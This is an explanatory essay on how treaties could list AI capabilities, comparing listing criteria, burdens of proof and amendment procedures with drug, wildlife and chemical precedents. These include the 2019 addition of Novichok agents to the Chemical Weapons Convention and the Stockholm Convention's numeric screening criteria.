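# Adding AI capabilities to a treaty schedule: listing criteria and standards of evidence

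## What a treaty schedule is and what a listing decision has to settle

A treaty schedule is a list of the items that a treaty controls, usually placed at the back and sometimes called an annex or appendix. The articles set out the duties, and the schedule lists the drugs, chemicals, species or goods those duties cover. For example, the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 has four schedules of drugs, and CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, has three appendices of animals and plants. No treaty in force appears to have a schedule of AI capabilities, meaning kinds of task that an AI system can do, such as giving someone substantial help in making a biological weapon. If states wanted to control such capabilities by treaty, they would have to decide what counts as an item, who may propose one, what evidence is enough to add it, and how it is removed. States have dealt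 with the same questions for drugs, wildlife and chemicals for decades.

Treaty drafters keep the list separate from the articles mainly so that it can be changed quickly. Amending the articles is slow because, under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. Ratification can take years, and meanwhile different members are bound by different versions. A schedule has its own, faster amendment procedure. Under CITES, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can add a species, and the entry takes effect 90 days after the meeting for every party that has not filed a reservation, which is an opt-out for that one entry.

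Members give up some control for this speed. A state that ratifies such a treaty accepts duties about items nobody has thought of yet, and it may be outvoted. Much of its protection comes from listing criteria, the written tests the parties use to judge a proposed item, which limit what a majority can add.

A treaty listing can impose anything from a reporting duty to a ban. CITES bars nearly all commercial trade in wild specimens of the species in its first appendix, but species in the second can still cross borders with an export permit. A listing under the Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals requires governments to state whether they will accept imports of the chemical, and requires exporting states to respect the answer. The Chemical Weapons Convention has three schedules, whose declaration and inspection requirements differ in strictness. Judging whether an item is dangerous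 enough to list therefore requires knowing what the listing would do, because evidence too weak to justify a worldwide ban may be enough to justify a reporting duty.

### From proposal to decision

A member state normally starts the process by submitting a proposal with evidence. The legal power to do this is called the right of initiative, and some treaties also give it to an international organisation. The secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, checks that the file is complete and sends it to the other members. A review committee of experts judges the evidence against the criteria and makes a recommendation. The conference of the parties, the meeting of all member states, then decides whether to follow it.

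The drug treaties split these roles a little differently. Under the 1971 convention, either a member state or the World Health Organization (WHO) can start the process, and a WHO expert committee reviews the drug. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 elected states, then decides by a two-thirds majority. WHO's findings are decisive on medical and scientific matters, but the Commission may also weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors. In 2015 the Commission considered a Chinese proposal to control ketamine, an anaesthetic also taken as a party drug. WHO's experts did not dispute the abuse but advised against control because ketamine is the only practical anaesthetic in many poor and rural areas and they expected controls to reduce the supply. The Commission postponed the decision.

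A listing can also fail when expert advisers support it. The Rotterdam Convention's review committee found that chrysotile asbestos met the criteria, but the convention's conference decides by consensus, and a small group of states has blocked the listing at successive meetings since 2006.

An AI schedule would rely unusually heavily on the review committee, because few states could check a proposal for themselves. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports figures that a UN envoy presented in November 2026, which show about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports UN Secretary-General António Guterres's observation that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never before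 taken part in any discussion on AI. The committee would need access to models held by a few companies, most of them based in the states with the most to lose from a listing.

### What the parties have to decide

A listing decision has to begin with a definition, because nobody can enforce a listing if two inspectors would disagree about whether it covers a given item.

A listing decision also has to settle how dangerous an item is, and people often confuse hazard with risk. Hazard is the harm an item could do, while risk also counts how likely that harm is in actual use. A bottle of bleach is equally hazardous in every house but much riskier in one with a toddler. The 1971 convention requires evidence of both. WHO must find that a drug can cause dependence and disturb the nervous system, or that its abuse and ill effects resemble those of a drug already on a schedule. It must also find sufficient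 evidence that people abuse the drug, or are likely to, badly enough to justify international control. A rule based on hazard alone would be easier to apply and would cover more items. For AI, governments do not yet agree even on which harms matter. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* describes sharply different perceptions of risk in the developed and developing worlds.

The ketamine proposal stalled because of concerns about the drug's legitimate uses. Some treaties provide for a socioeconomic evaluation, which weighs the costs, benefits and alternatives of controlling an item, and many allow exemptions from a listing. For example, doctors can still prescribe most of the drugs on the 1971 schedules.

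A dangerous item with few good uses may still be a poor candidate for listing if nobody can control it. An item is controllable if states can in practice restrict and check its movement or use. This depends partly on foreign availability, meaning whether buyers can get the same thing from states or suppliers outside the control. At an AI safety summit in Barbados in November 2026, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that her government should have, as a condition of sale, a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, according to allAfrica. Such a switch could work for a model that runs on the seller's servers, but not for one whose files people have already downloaded.

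The burden of proof determines which side must produce the evidence, and so which side loses if there is too little. For example, a landlord who wants to keep a tenant's deposit has to show the damage, and without evidence such as photographs the tenant gets the money back. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to support a decision. A football referee can award a foul on what he thinks he saw, but a video review overturns the call only for a clear error. Weight of evidence means judging all the available evidence together instead of testing against one fixed number. A parent does this when keeping a child at home for a flushed face, a lost appetite and a bad night, although the thermometer shows no fever. Precaution is the principle that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay protective action. Most people follow it when they avoid eating wild mushrooms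 they cannot identify.

A precautionary rule lets a decision rest on incomplete evidence, but somebody still has to provide that evidence, so precaution is not the same as a reversed burden of proof. The 1992 Rio Declaration ties precaution to threats of serious or irreversible damage, so a proposer who relied on that wording would have to show at least that the threat is plausible.

These rules can decide a case when evidence is thin, as it often is on AI. In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The letter is quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If a state that proposes a listing carries the burden, this finding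 is only part of its case, because the state must also show that such systems would be dangerous. If developers carry the burden, the same finding could be enough to stop the next model. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, have proposed putting the burden on developers, who would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The company's proposal is for an industry standard and has no legal force.

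The institute also wrote that it believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. Such a tentative belief would probably fail a strict standard of proof, but it might be enough under a precautionary rule, at least for a light measure such as compulsory reporting.

### Why an AI capability is an odd item for a list

Ketamine has a structural formula, so customs laboratories in Lagos and Lima can test the same powder and agree on what it is. A capability has only a description in words, which leaves much open to interpretation. The meaning of "substantial help in making a biological weapon" depends on who gets the help (a novice or a trained microbiologist), what they could have found without it, and which steps of the work count. Even the term "artificial intelligence" is unsettled. A US executive order of 29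 September 2026 directed agencies to use "super intelligence" instead where the law allows and to propose a federal definition of the new term within 60 days, as Business Standard reported in *US AI accord*.

Listing ketamine would also affect little besides ketamine, whereas an AI model has many capabilities, and the same skill can help an attacker exploit a security hole or an engineer close it. Developers can train a model to refuse some requests or filter its output, but regulators cannot take the hacking ability off the market and leave the rest of the model available. They can act only on the whole model, its safeguards or who gets access. A capability entry would therefore have to specify what its duties apply to. There would also be more legitimate uses to weigh, since a strict rule about one ability could restrict translation, programming and medical research done with the same system.

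Evaluators cannot observe a capability directly, either. They infer it from dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a system can do a specified harmful task or a safe stand-in for one, or can help a person do it. To assess help, they try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do the task with the AI system than with the other means they have. Success in such a test is good evidence that the capability exists, but failure is much weaker evidence that it does not, because elicitation, the effort to bring out the system's best performance, may have fallen short. If this is right, adding a model's capability to a list would be easier to justify than removing it, whatever the formal rules on burden of proof.

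A single agreed number would make listing simpler, but perplexity, the measure OpenAI has suggested, would be a poor definition of a listed item. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI wants developers to use it alongside other evaluations and, according to People Matters, calls it the company's closest approximation of model IQ. Because perplexity tracks general ability, a review committee could not tell from it whether a model can help someone culture a pathogen or break into a power company. It might still serve as a trigger for closer testing.

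Finally, a capability can change while the model stays the same. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to a language model's prompts raised its score on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. Similarly, a model that can run code and browse the web can finish tasks that the same model cannot finish without those tools. A chemical's toxicity does not increase when someone finds a better way to test it. An evaluation result therefore applies to the model with the tools, prompts and effort used in the test, and a model that fell below a threshold could later pass it without any new training. An entry on a schedule would need either to fix the test conditions or to require repeated testing.

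### Where international AI talks stand

Several sets of talks were under way at the end of November 2026, but none had publicly produced a treaty text. The United States and China agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two countries to share practices for testing advanced models before release, and they have agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement contained this, as VOA noted in *US, China leaders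 agree on human control of military SI*. Four days later, at the Barbados summit, Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit did not aim at a treaty or binding rules, Mediafax reported. Britain, which presides over the G20 group of large economies in 2027, wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, as the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. Many of the leading developers are American, so a schedule that did not bind the United States would miss much of what it was meant to control.

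The nearest thing to a list is in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary domestic document that Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promise to monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and to keep them from hacking into technical systems (Republic World, *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*). These are subject areas, and the word "like" leaves the set open. The accord specifies no single testing method or common auditor, according to Business Standard, and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

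Britain's proposal rests on four broad guardrails (human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit). The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, sets general duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Neither lists capabilities. Researchers and campaigners have gone further in their own draft treaties. Among governments, the work closest to what a schedule would need is on testing. Guterres wants his framework to include common approaches to testing, and the AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Without agreed tests, two states could assess the same model and disagree about whether it had a listed capability.

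## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the addition of Novichok agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and a network of laboratories, which an AI schedule would lack at the start. The treaty bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It entered into force in 1997 and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague runs it. Its three schedules list the chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection.

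The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention left its lists of chemicals unchanged for 22 years. During that time, a former Soviet chemist and several reference books described the Novichoks, a group of powerful nerve agents that Schedule 1, the strictest list, did not cover. Published claims that these agents existed date from the 1990s, and writers proposed structures for them in the late 2000s. The members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in November 2019, after someone had used one in an English city. The convention's written criteria for listing chemicals explain only part of the delay.

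### The guidelines for the three schedules

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* opens with separate guidelines for each schedule. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with hardly any use except as weapons. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with commercial uses that industry makes in smaller quantities, and Schedule 3 covers those it makes in bulk. The guidelines cover five factors.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
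|---|---|---|---|
| Past as a weapon | Developed, produced, stockpiled or used as one | No such criterion | Produced, stockpiled or used as one |
| Likeness to listed chemicals | Structure close to that of a Schedule 1 agent, with comparable properties known or expected | No such criterion | No such criterion |
| Toxicity and other properties | "High" risk; properties that "would" enable use as a weapon | "Significant" risk; properties that "could" | "Risk"; properties that "might" |
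| Role as a precursor (an ingredient for making another chemical) | Used in the final single stage of making a Schedule 1 agent | Used in a final-stage reaction, or otherwise important, in making a Schedule 1 agent or a toxic chemical on Schedule 2 | Important in making a Schedule 1 chemical or a Schedule 2 precursor |
| Legitimate use | Little or none | Not produced in large commercial quantities | May be produced in large commercial quantities |

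A chemical's past counts towards Schedule 1 even if no army ever fired it, because "developed" is enough. Schedule 3 leaves out that word.

Similarity to a listed agent is the most permissive criterion. It lets members list an untested substance if its structure is close to that agent's and they can expect it to behave similarly. An AI schedule could likewise presume that a model built much like one with a listed capability has that capability too, which would greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. But how a model is built is probably a poorer guide to its capabilities than a molecule's structure is to its toxicity, so developers would need a way to rebut the presumption.

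The toxicity criteria describe a "high" risk for Schedule 1, a "significant" risk for Schedule 2 and simply a "risk" for Schedule 3, and their verbs weaken in the same order. The guidelines don't define any of these words with a number, such as a lethal dose or a tonnage, so two chemists with the same data could disagree about which schedule a chemical belongs in. Toxicity alone is never enough, because the guidelines also require "other properties" that make a weapon possible.

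A chemical's legitimate uses often decide which schedule it is on. Armies used phosgene in the First World War, and its history as a weapon is as clear as that of any Schedule 1 chemical. It is on Schedule 3 because industry needs huge amounts of it to make plastics. But a legitimate use does not always keep a chemical off Schedule 1, which includes a nitrogen mustard that doctors have given to cancer patients since the 1940s.

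Members can reach results like these because the criteria only "shall be taken into account". No criterion has a stated weight, and a chemical does not have to meet all of them. The Schedule 1 guidelines cover chemicals that have a history as weapons or "otherwise" pose a high risk, which suggests that meeting one of these criteria can be enough. The guidelines also set no standard of proof. Negotiators who wanted an AI schedule to cover dangers they could not foresee might like this looseness, but it gives an outvoted state little basis for challenging a decision.

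### How members change a schedule

The procedure is in the convention's fifteenth article, reproduced in *Article XV Amendments*. It has six steps:

1. Any member state sends the proposed text, with "the necessary information", to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff (the Technical Secretariat). Other states and the Director-General may add information.
2. Within 60 days of receiving the proposal, the Director-General evaluates its consequences for the convention and sends the evaluation to all members.
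3. Within 90 days of the same date, the Executive Council, a body of 41 elected member states, recommends adoption or rejection.
4. Members have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation stands, whichever way it went.
5. If a single state objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session, by consensus if it can and otherwise by a two-thirds majority.
6. An approved change takes effect for every member 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or the Conference sets a different period.

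The deadlines for evaluation and recommendation run from the same date, so the Council may have only 30 days with the Director-General's findings. An uncontested proposal can be binding within about a year. Amending the articles is far harder, because one negative vote at the amendment conference defeats the change, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. A single state that objects to a schedule change can only refer the matter to the Conference. Unlike parties to CITES, it cannot opt out afterwards.

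Silence counts as consent, so those who oppose a recommendation must act to stop it. The procedure has no review committee. Article XV gives no role to the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts, which takes part only if the Director-General asks for its advice. The Director-General cannot start a listing, whereas the World Health Organization can under the 1971 drug convention.

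A state would use the same procedure to remove a chemical, but the guidelines cover only whether a chemical "should be included" and contain no test for when a listed one is no longer dangerous enough to stay on the schedule.

### Why an unlisted agent can still be illegal

Article II of the convention defines chemical weapons by intended purpose, and the drafters wrote into the annex that the schedules are not a definition. Any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a purpose the convention allows, such as industry, research or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Chlorine, for example, is on no schedule, and a waterworks may store tonnes of it, but anyone who drops it on a town has used a chemical weapon.

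Using a Novichok was already illegal before 2019. Listing adds routine checking. Under Schedule 1, a state may make the chemicals only at a few declared sites, which it must describe in detail to the OPCW. It must also report each year on past and planned work, accept inspections and give notice of any transfer to another member. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) notes an exemption for laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year in total for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes.

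### Published claims that nobody could verify

Western governments knew of the Soviet programme by the 1990s, according to Costanzi and Koblentz, but did not try to include Novichoks in the original schedules because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and revealing a new class of nerve agent that others might then make. *Assassinations and Top Secret Chemicals*, a blog post from Law in Action, quotes Koblentz on the further worry that listing the agents would open a "Pandora's box" by forcing governments to regulate their ingredients too, at some cost to the chemical industry.

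In the late 2000s Vil Mirzayanov, a whistleblower who had been an analytical chemist in the Soviet programme, published what he said were the structures of Novichok agents. The Scientific Advisory Board took up the subject in 2011. According to an OPCW paper for the 2013 review conference, the board concluded that it had "insufficient information to comment on the existence or properties" of Novichoks. It recommended no change to the schedules and pointed out that the convention's definition of chemical weapons would cover any such agent anyway. This general ban made it easier to delay listing them.

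*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, by Kelle, who worked at the OPCW during the dispute, explains why the many publications on these agents provided little evidence. Different publications gave different structures for the same agents, and many of the structures came with no experimental data. The main exception was a set of Soviet papers and patents from the 1960s and 1970s on one group of compounds, the formaldoximes, but these did not link the compounds to weapons and mentioned, mostly indirectly, uses as pesticides. Decades later, writers outside Russia began calling these compounds Novichoks without giving evidence that readers could check. Patents for antidotes and protective equipment then included the name in their lists of nerve agents, so the number of mentions grew mostly through repetition.

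An AI review committee would face a similar problem if it counted news reports, company announcements and papers as separate evidence when all of them were based on one test by one developer.

### The Salisbury samples

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, and his daughter. Two police officers were also poisoned. Britain told the Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, which Russia denied. Britain then asked the OPCW to send its own team.

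The team took blood and environmental samples, and several of the OPCW's designated laboratories analysed them separately. They all found the same chemical, which matched the one Britain had reported. Kelle notes that the OPCW's published summary described it only as a toxic chemical and did not call it a Novichok. But in a statement of 18 April, published as *OPCW Executive Council meeting*, the British delegation told the Council that the OPCW had verified the finding of a Novichok.

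The narrower finding was enough for a listing because it established that the chemical existed, had poisoned people, and was not covered by any schedule. States did not have to agree on who had used it or what to call it. The entries they eventually adopted describe molecular structures and do not use the word Novichok.

Several governments soon called for a change to the schedules, but they directed their requests to the secretariat, which could not formally propose one. At a Council meeting on 4 April, Guatemala asked the secretariat to tell members whether the incident might call for the Article XV procedure. Two weeks later Italy wanted the secretariat and the scientific board to propose measures. Russia also recommended that the Director-General prepare a draft decision on changing the schedules. None of them filed a proposal, though any of them could have done so that day. Kelle thinks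 they had not fully appreciated that a member state had to make the formal request. The first formal proposal from a member state came six months later.

The Director-General could ask for information, and did so on 2 May in OPCW's *Request for Information from States Parties on New Types of Nerve Agents* (2018). He wrote that no peer-reviewed paper had reported anything about the Salisbury chemical and that future discussions needed "a clear, factual basis". He asked the board to compile the structures that people had suggested, find out whether anyone had made them, summarise credible data on toxicity, detection and treatment, look for other uses for the chemicals, and identify the gaps. He also asked states for any relevant information by the end of the month.

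Only Russia publicly acknowledged answering. According to Kelle, it sent copies of scientific papers and patents that Russian officials had already cited to suggest that Western states might have invented the agents. Some governments may have replied in confidence. The most likely reason for the public silence is the long-standing fear of spreading weapons knowledge. Delegates raised that danger throughout the debate, and the board itself urged states to share data in ways that kept the risk low.

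The board reported at the start of July that it had found several candidate families of chemicals, but no commercial source or current use for any of them. As in 2011, it could not verify the published claims about their properties or whether they were Novichoks. This time, though, it recommended that members consider changing the schedules. Three days before the report came out, two people in nearby Amesbury had been exposed to the same chemical from a discarded perfume bottle. One of them, Dawn Sturgess, died.

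### A broad proposal and a narrow one

On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed listing two large families of chemicals. The sponsors' diplomats said that one of these included the Salisbury agent. Kelle calculates that the descriptions covered about 300 billion possible molecules, not counting several kinds of variant that would make the number limitless. Almost none of these molecules had been made, so the case for listing nearly all of them had to be based on their similarity to known agents.

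The proposal drew criticism for its breadth, since some molecules in the families might not be very toxic. Its example chemicals also did not match anything previously published as a Novichok. Sanders-Zakre, in *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC*, reports that the Russian foreign ministry called the proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view" and one of the chemicals "theoretical". The sponsors may have picked unfamiliar examples to avoid advertising a working weapon, though they did not say so publicly. Russia had a point that an entry defined this way includes harmless substances, but this did little harm in this case because nobody was using them.

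At the end of November, Russia filed its own package, in five parts. Two covered seven chemicals from the joint proposal's families. The third was one more chemical that Mirzayanov had described. The fourth was two families of carbamates, nerve agents unrelated to Novichoks, which the United States had researched during the Cold War but never turned into weapons. The fifth was a group of 14 formaldoximes, the compounds from the Soviet papers.

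The Director-General's evaluation of the joint proposal identified no obstacle to listing either family. On 14 January 2019, the last day of its 90-day review period, the Council agreed by consensus to recommend adoption, and Russia dissociated itself without opposing the decision. The evaluation of the Russian package found that the formaldoximes did not meet the Schedule 1 guidelines. Kelle also considered them an unlikely match for the Salisbury agent, which had persisted in the environment, because formaldoximes should break down quickly. The Council had no serious objection to the other four parts of the package, but Russia had submitted all five together, and the Council rejected the whole package on 25 February.

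The evaluation is not binding under Article XV, but no state got a proposal adopted after a negative one. This may be partly because the guidelines gave the Director-General's staff criteria for judging the formaldoximes. The guidelines are loose, but they were strict enough to exclude a group whose only connection to weapons was the name later authors had given it.

### Two objections and a bargain

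In April 2019 Russia objected to the recommendation on the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's proposal. Each objection was enough to send the proposal concerned to the Conference in November. Canada's foreign ministry said it was "very alarmed" by the obstruction. Russia's objection delayed the joint entries by about eight months, since they would otherwise have taken effect around October 2019.

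Russia suggested merging the texts, but the sponsors of the other proposal refused. In September Russia dropped the formaldoximes from its proposal, which left nothing in either text that the Director-General's staff had faulted. The Conference adopted both proposals together by consensus on 27 November. The sponsors' proposal added the two broad families, and Russia's added the single chemical and the carbamates. Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* quotes the Director-General, Fernando Arias, noting that this was the first change to the chemical lists since the convention began.

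The two decisions, both printed in Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023), rest on different evidence. The decision on the joint proposal cites the laboratory findings from Salisbury and Amesbury. The decision on the Russian proposal cites only the Director-General's evaluation and the talks among the four governments, and no incident. Both state, in nearly the same words, that the chemicals meet the Schedule 1 criteria, but neither goes through the criteria one by one. They give later states little guidance on how much evidence is enough.

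Economic interests played little part in the decision. OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Eighth Session* (2019) mentions the secretariat's assessment that none of the proposed chemicals had industrial or commercial uses, so the secretariat expected little change in what members would have to declare. The US Commerce Department asked companies for comments in August 2019 to check this. Listing an AI capability would almost never involve so few economic interests.

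### What moved the states

The criteria would have allowed a listing much earlier. Under the Schedule 1 guidelines, it is enough for a chemical to have been developed as a weapon, and some governments apparently had good reason to believe that the Soviet Union had developed these agents. No state proposed a listing for about a decade after Mirzayanov's book. A proposal then followed within eight months of a confirmed use.

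The confirmed use of a Novichok agent produced samples that several laboratories could check without relying on intelligence services. It also weakened the case for secrecy, because by May 2018 scientific magazines and journals were discussing the agent's likely structure. And it gave Britain and its allies, who expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats over the attack, a strong political motive to act. One case cannot show which of these effects mattered most.

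In the spring of 2018, the advisory board also advised members on Schedule 3 chemicals that industry makes in high volumes. By June 2019, according to the same OPCW report, members had discussed no proposals in response. No attack with these chemicals had pushed them to act. But the chemicals also have large markets, unlike Novichoks, so the comparison is rough and only suggestive.

Members also listed the carbamates, although nobody is known to have used them as weapons. The US Army had held patents on them since the 1980s, which showed that a government had studied them for military use. Members decided on them alongside a proposal that most of them badly wanted and that Russia had shown it could delay. It seems to have taken a confirmed use to get members to amend the schedules, and once they were doing so, they could add chemicals with weaker evidence as part of a deal.

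If governments treated AI the same way, they would schedule a capability only after someone had done visible harm with it. That would be harder to excuse for AI than for nerve agents. Outsiders could not check Mirzayanov's claims without making the agents, which would have been dangerous and possibly illegal, but an independent laboratory with access to a model can often repeat a developer's test, or a safe version of it, before anyone is hurt. A result that several laboratories had reproduced could then partly serve the same purpose as the Salisbury samples did as evidence, although it would not give governments the political motive to act.

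### From adoption to enforcement

The Director-General announced the approval on 10 December 2019, and OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) puts entry into force 180 days later, on 7 June 2020. Kelle gives 20 June, which does not match the 180-day period. Canada's treaty series records entry into force for Canada on 5 February 2021, perhaps because of domestic legislation, which the OPCW had told all members to review.

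Members had never added a chemical before, and the convention had no specific rules on what they must declare after a change. The secretariat had to work out rules from provisions written for states joining the treaty. It decided that sites already working with the new chemicals could carry on, but members had to declare a site by 2 October 2020 if its work was to continue into 2021. An AI schedule would need such rules from the start, because companies may already be selling models with a capability by the time members list it.

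Because of the long lead time, a member state could also dismantle a site before June 2020 and not have to declare it. In April 2018, a month after the Salisbury attack, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks were first developed. Russia linked the demolition to the completed destruction of its declared chemical weapons, but Costanzi and Koblentz point out that it would also spare Russia the new declaration.

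### A near relative outside the list

In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz argued that members should extend the single-chemical entry from the Russian package to the whole family around that chemical, just as the joint proposal covered two whole families. They warned that someone could otherwise develop a close variant that Schedule 1 did not cover.

In August 2020, about ten weeks after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. Germany, where he was treated, asked the OPCW for help, and analysis of his samples found a nerve agent that was on no schedule, which bore out the earlier warning. According to Kelle, the agent's structure combined features of one of the new broad families with features of the single-chemical entry.

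The broad entries describe families that include billions of harmless or imaginary molecules, and Kelle points out that such descriptions are hard for customs officers and other non-chemists to apply. The narrow entry names one molecule, which makes it easy to apply but also simple to get around. Drafters of capability entries would face the same choice. An entry that read "finds and exploits flaws in industrial control systems" would cover many useful security tools, while an entry tied to the exact tasks and pass mark of one test would miss a model that could do nearly the same thing in a slightly different setting.

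The convention's general-purpose criterion bans the use of toxic chemicals as weapons whether or not the schedules list them. The agent used to poison Navalny was therefore a banned weapon even if it was unlisted. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other members of the convention used its clarification procedure to formally question Russia about the poisoning. According to Kelle, Russia's reply did not address their questions. If an AI treaty had a schedule but no similar general prohibition, states would have no treaty breach to ask about when a dangerous capability fell just outside an entry.

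## The Stockholm Convention's screening numbers and the chemicals that did not fit them

The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants uses numbers for some of its criteria, whereas the guidelines in the Chemical Weapons Convention grade chemicals with words such as "high" and "significant". Governments adopted it in 2001 to control chemicals that last for years, build up in animals and people, and travel far from where they were used. It initially covered 12 chemicals, including the insecticide DDT and the PCBs once common in electrical equipment. Members must eliminate the chemicals in Annex A, restrict those in Annex B and limit accidental production of those in Annex C.

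A review committee of 31 government-nominated experts first checks each proposal against the screening criteria in Annex D. If a chemical passes, the committee more fully assesses its risks and the costs of controlling it before the conference of the parties decides. Passing the screening therefore does not commit governments to a ban.

### What the numbers measure

Annex D of the Stockholm Convention, *Information Requirements and Screening Criteria*, has four criteria. Three include a number, and all four allow other evidence.

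| Criterion | Number | Other evidence that can satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life over two months in water, or over six months in soil or sediment | Evidence that the chemical is "otherwise sufficiently persistent" |
| Bioaccumulation (build-up in living things) | Bioconcentration or bioaccumulation factor over 5,000 in aquatic species or, where there are no such data, log Kow over 5 | Other reasons for concern, such as high accumulation in other species or high toxicity; monitoring data from living things |
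| Long-range transport | Half-life over two days in air, for a chemical that travels largely by air | Worrying levels far from any source; monitoring data showing that air, water or migratory species may have carried the chemical |
| Adverse effects | None | Evidence of harm to health or the environment, or toxicity data showing the potential for it |

A half-life is the time it takes for half of a substance to break down. If a chemical's half-life in water is two months, less than 2% of it is left after a year. If its half-life in soil is six months, a quarter is left.

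The bioconcentration factor is the concentration of a chemical in a fish divided by its concentration in the surrounding water. The bioaccumulation factor also counts what the fish takes in with its food. At a factor of 5,000, fish in water with one microgram of the chemical per litre contain five milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Measuring this takes live animals and weeks of work, so the annex allows an easier substitute. Chemists mix the substance with water and octanol, an oily alcohol that behaves somewhat like body fat, and compare the concentrations. They report the ratio as a logarithm, log Kow, so a value of 5 means that the concentration in the octanol is 100,000 times higher. Proposers may use this figure only "in the absence of such data", so they cannot use it to replace a low measurement in fish.

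The Convention screens for a half-life in air of more than two days because a chemical needs time to travel far. In two days, a wind of 20 kilometres an hour covers almost 1,000 kilometres, and half of a chemical with a two-day half-life is still in the air.

A proposal has to satisfy all four criteria, but each criterion lists alternative ways to meet it, joined by "or", so a chemical that misses a cutoff can still pass on other evidence. The committee's interim chair, Peter Dawson, relied on this wording in January 2022 when two members disputed whether the pesticide chlorpyrifos travels far enough, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 January 2022* (2022). The committee is also supposed to apply the criteria "in a flexible and transparent way", as Guardans (2024) notes in *Global monitoring of persistent organic pollutants (POPs) in biota, water and sediments*.

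In practice, there is little argument about persistence when a chemical's half-life in soil is seven months, because that exceeds the numerical threshold. If it is five months, the proposer has to persuade the committee that the chemical is "otherwise sufficiently persistent", and the annex has no test for that phrase.

### Perfluorinated acids and the bioaccumulation cutoff

Perfluorinated acids are industrial chemicals that repel water and grease, used in products such as firefighting foam. They hardly break down, and they spread around the world in water and air, but they fall below the bioaccumulation cutoff. The experts who developed the criteria in the late 1990s knew mostly chlorinated compounds that dissolve in fat. Perfluorinated acids bind mainly to proteins, and a fish can shed them into the water through its gills, which a seal or a polar bear cannot do.

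McLachlan (2018), in *Can the Stockholm convention address the spectrum of chemicals*, describes how the committee dealt with PFOS, one of the chemicals that did not fit the screening numbers. The committee acknowledged that the bioconcentration factor of PFOS in fish was below 5,000, but relied on evidence that PFOS becomes more concentrated up the food chain in air-breathing predators and that animals in remote regions carry high levels of it. Annex D accepts either high accumulation in other species or monitoring data as an alternative to the 5,000 threshold. The convention's members listed PFOS in 2009.

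PFOA, a close relative of PFOS, was a harder case. Some studies found that it became more concentrated up the food chain and others did not, and the committee relied on a selection of those that did. McLachlan, writing before the members had decided, thought this evidence was weaker than the evidence on PFOS. He also thought the bioaccumulation criterion measured the wrong thing, because PFOA's behaviour in fish has little bearing on the danger to people, who can get most of their PFOA from drinking water. He argued that the committee would have to waive the criterion altogether for a chemical that the body quickly breaks down or excretes but that could still do harm if people drank it every day.

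A waiver may not be necessary, because Annex D lists "high toxicity" among the other reasons for concern under its bioaccumulation criterion. However, a committee that relied on this provision would be finding that a chemical meets the bioaccumulation criterion because it is toxic.

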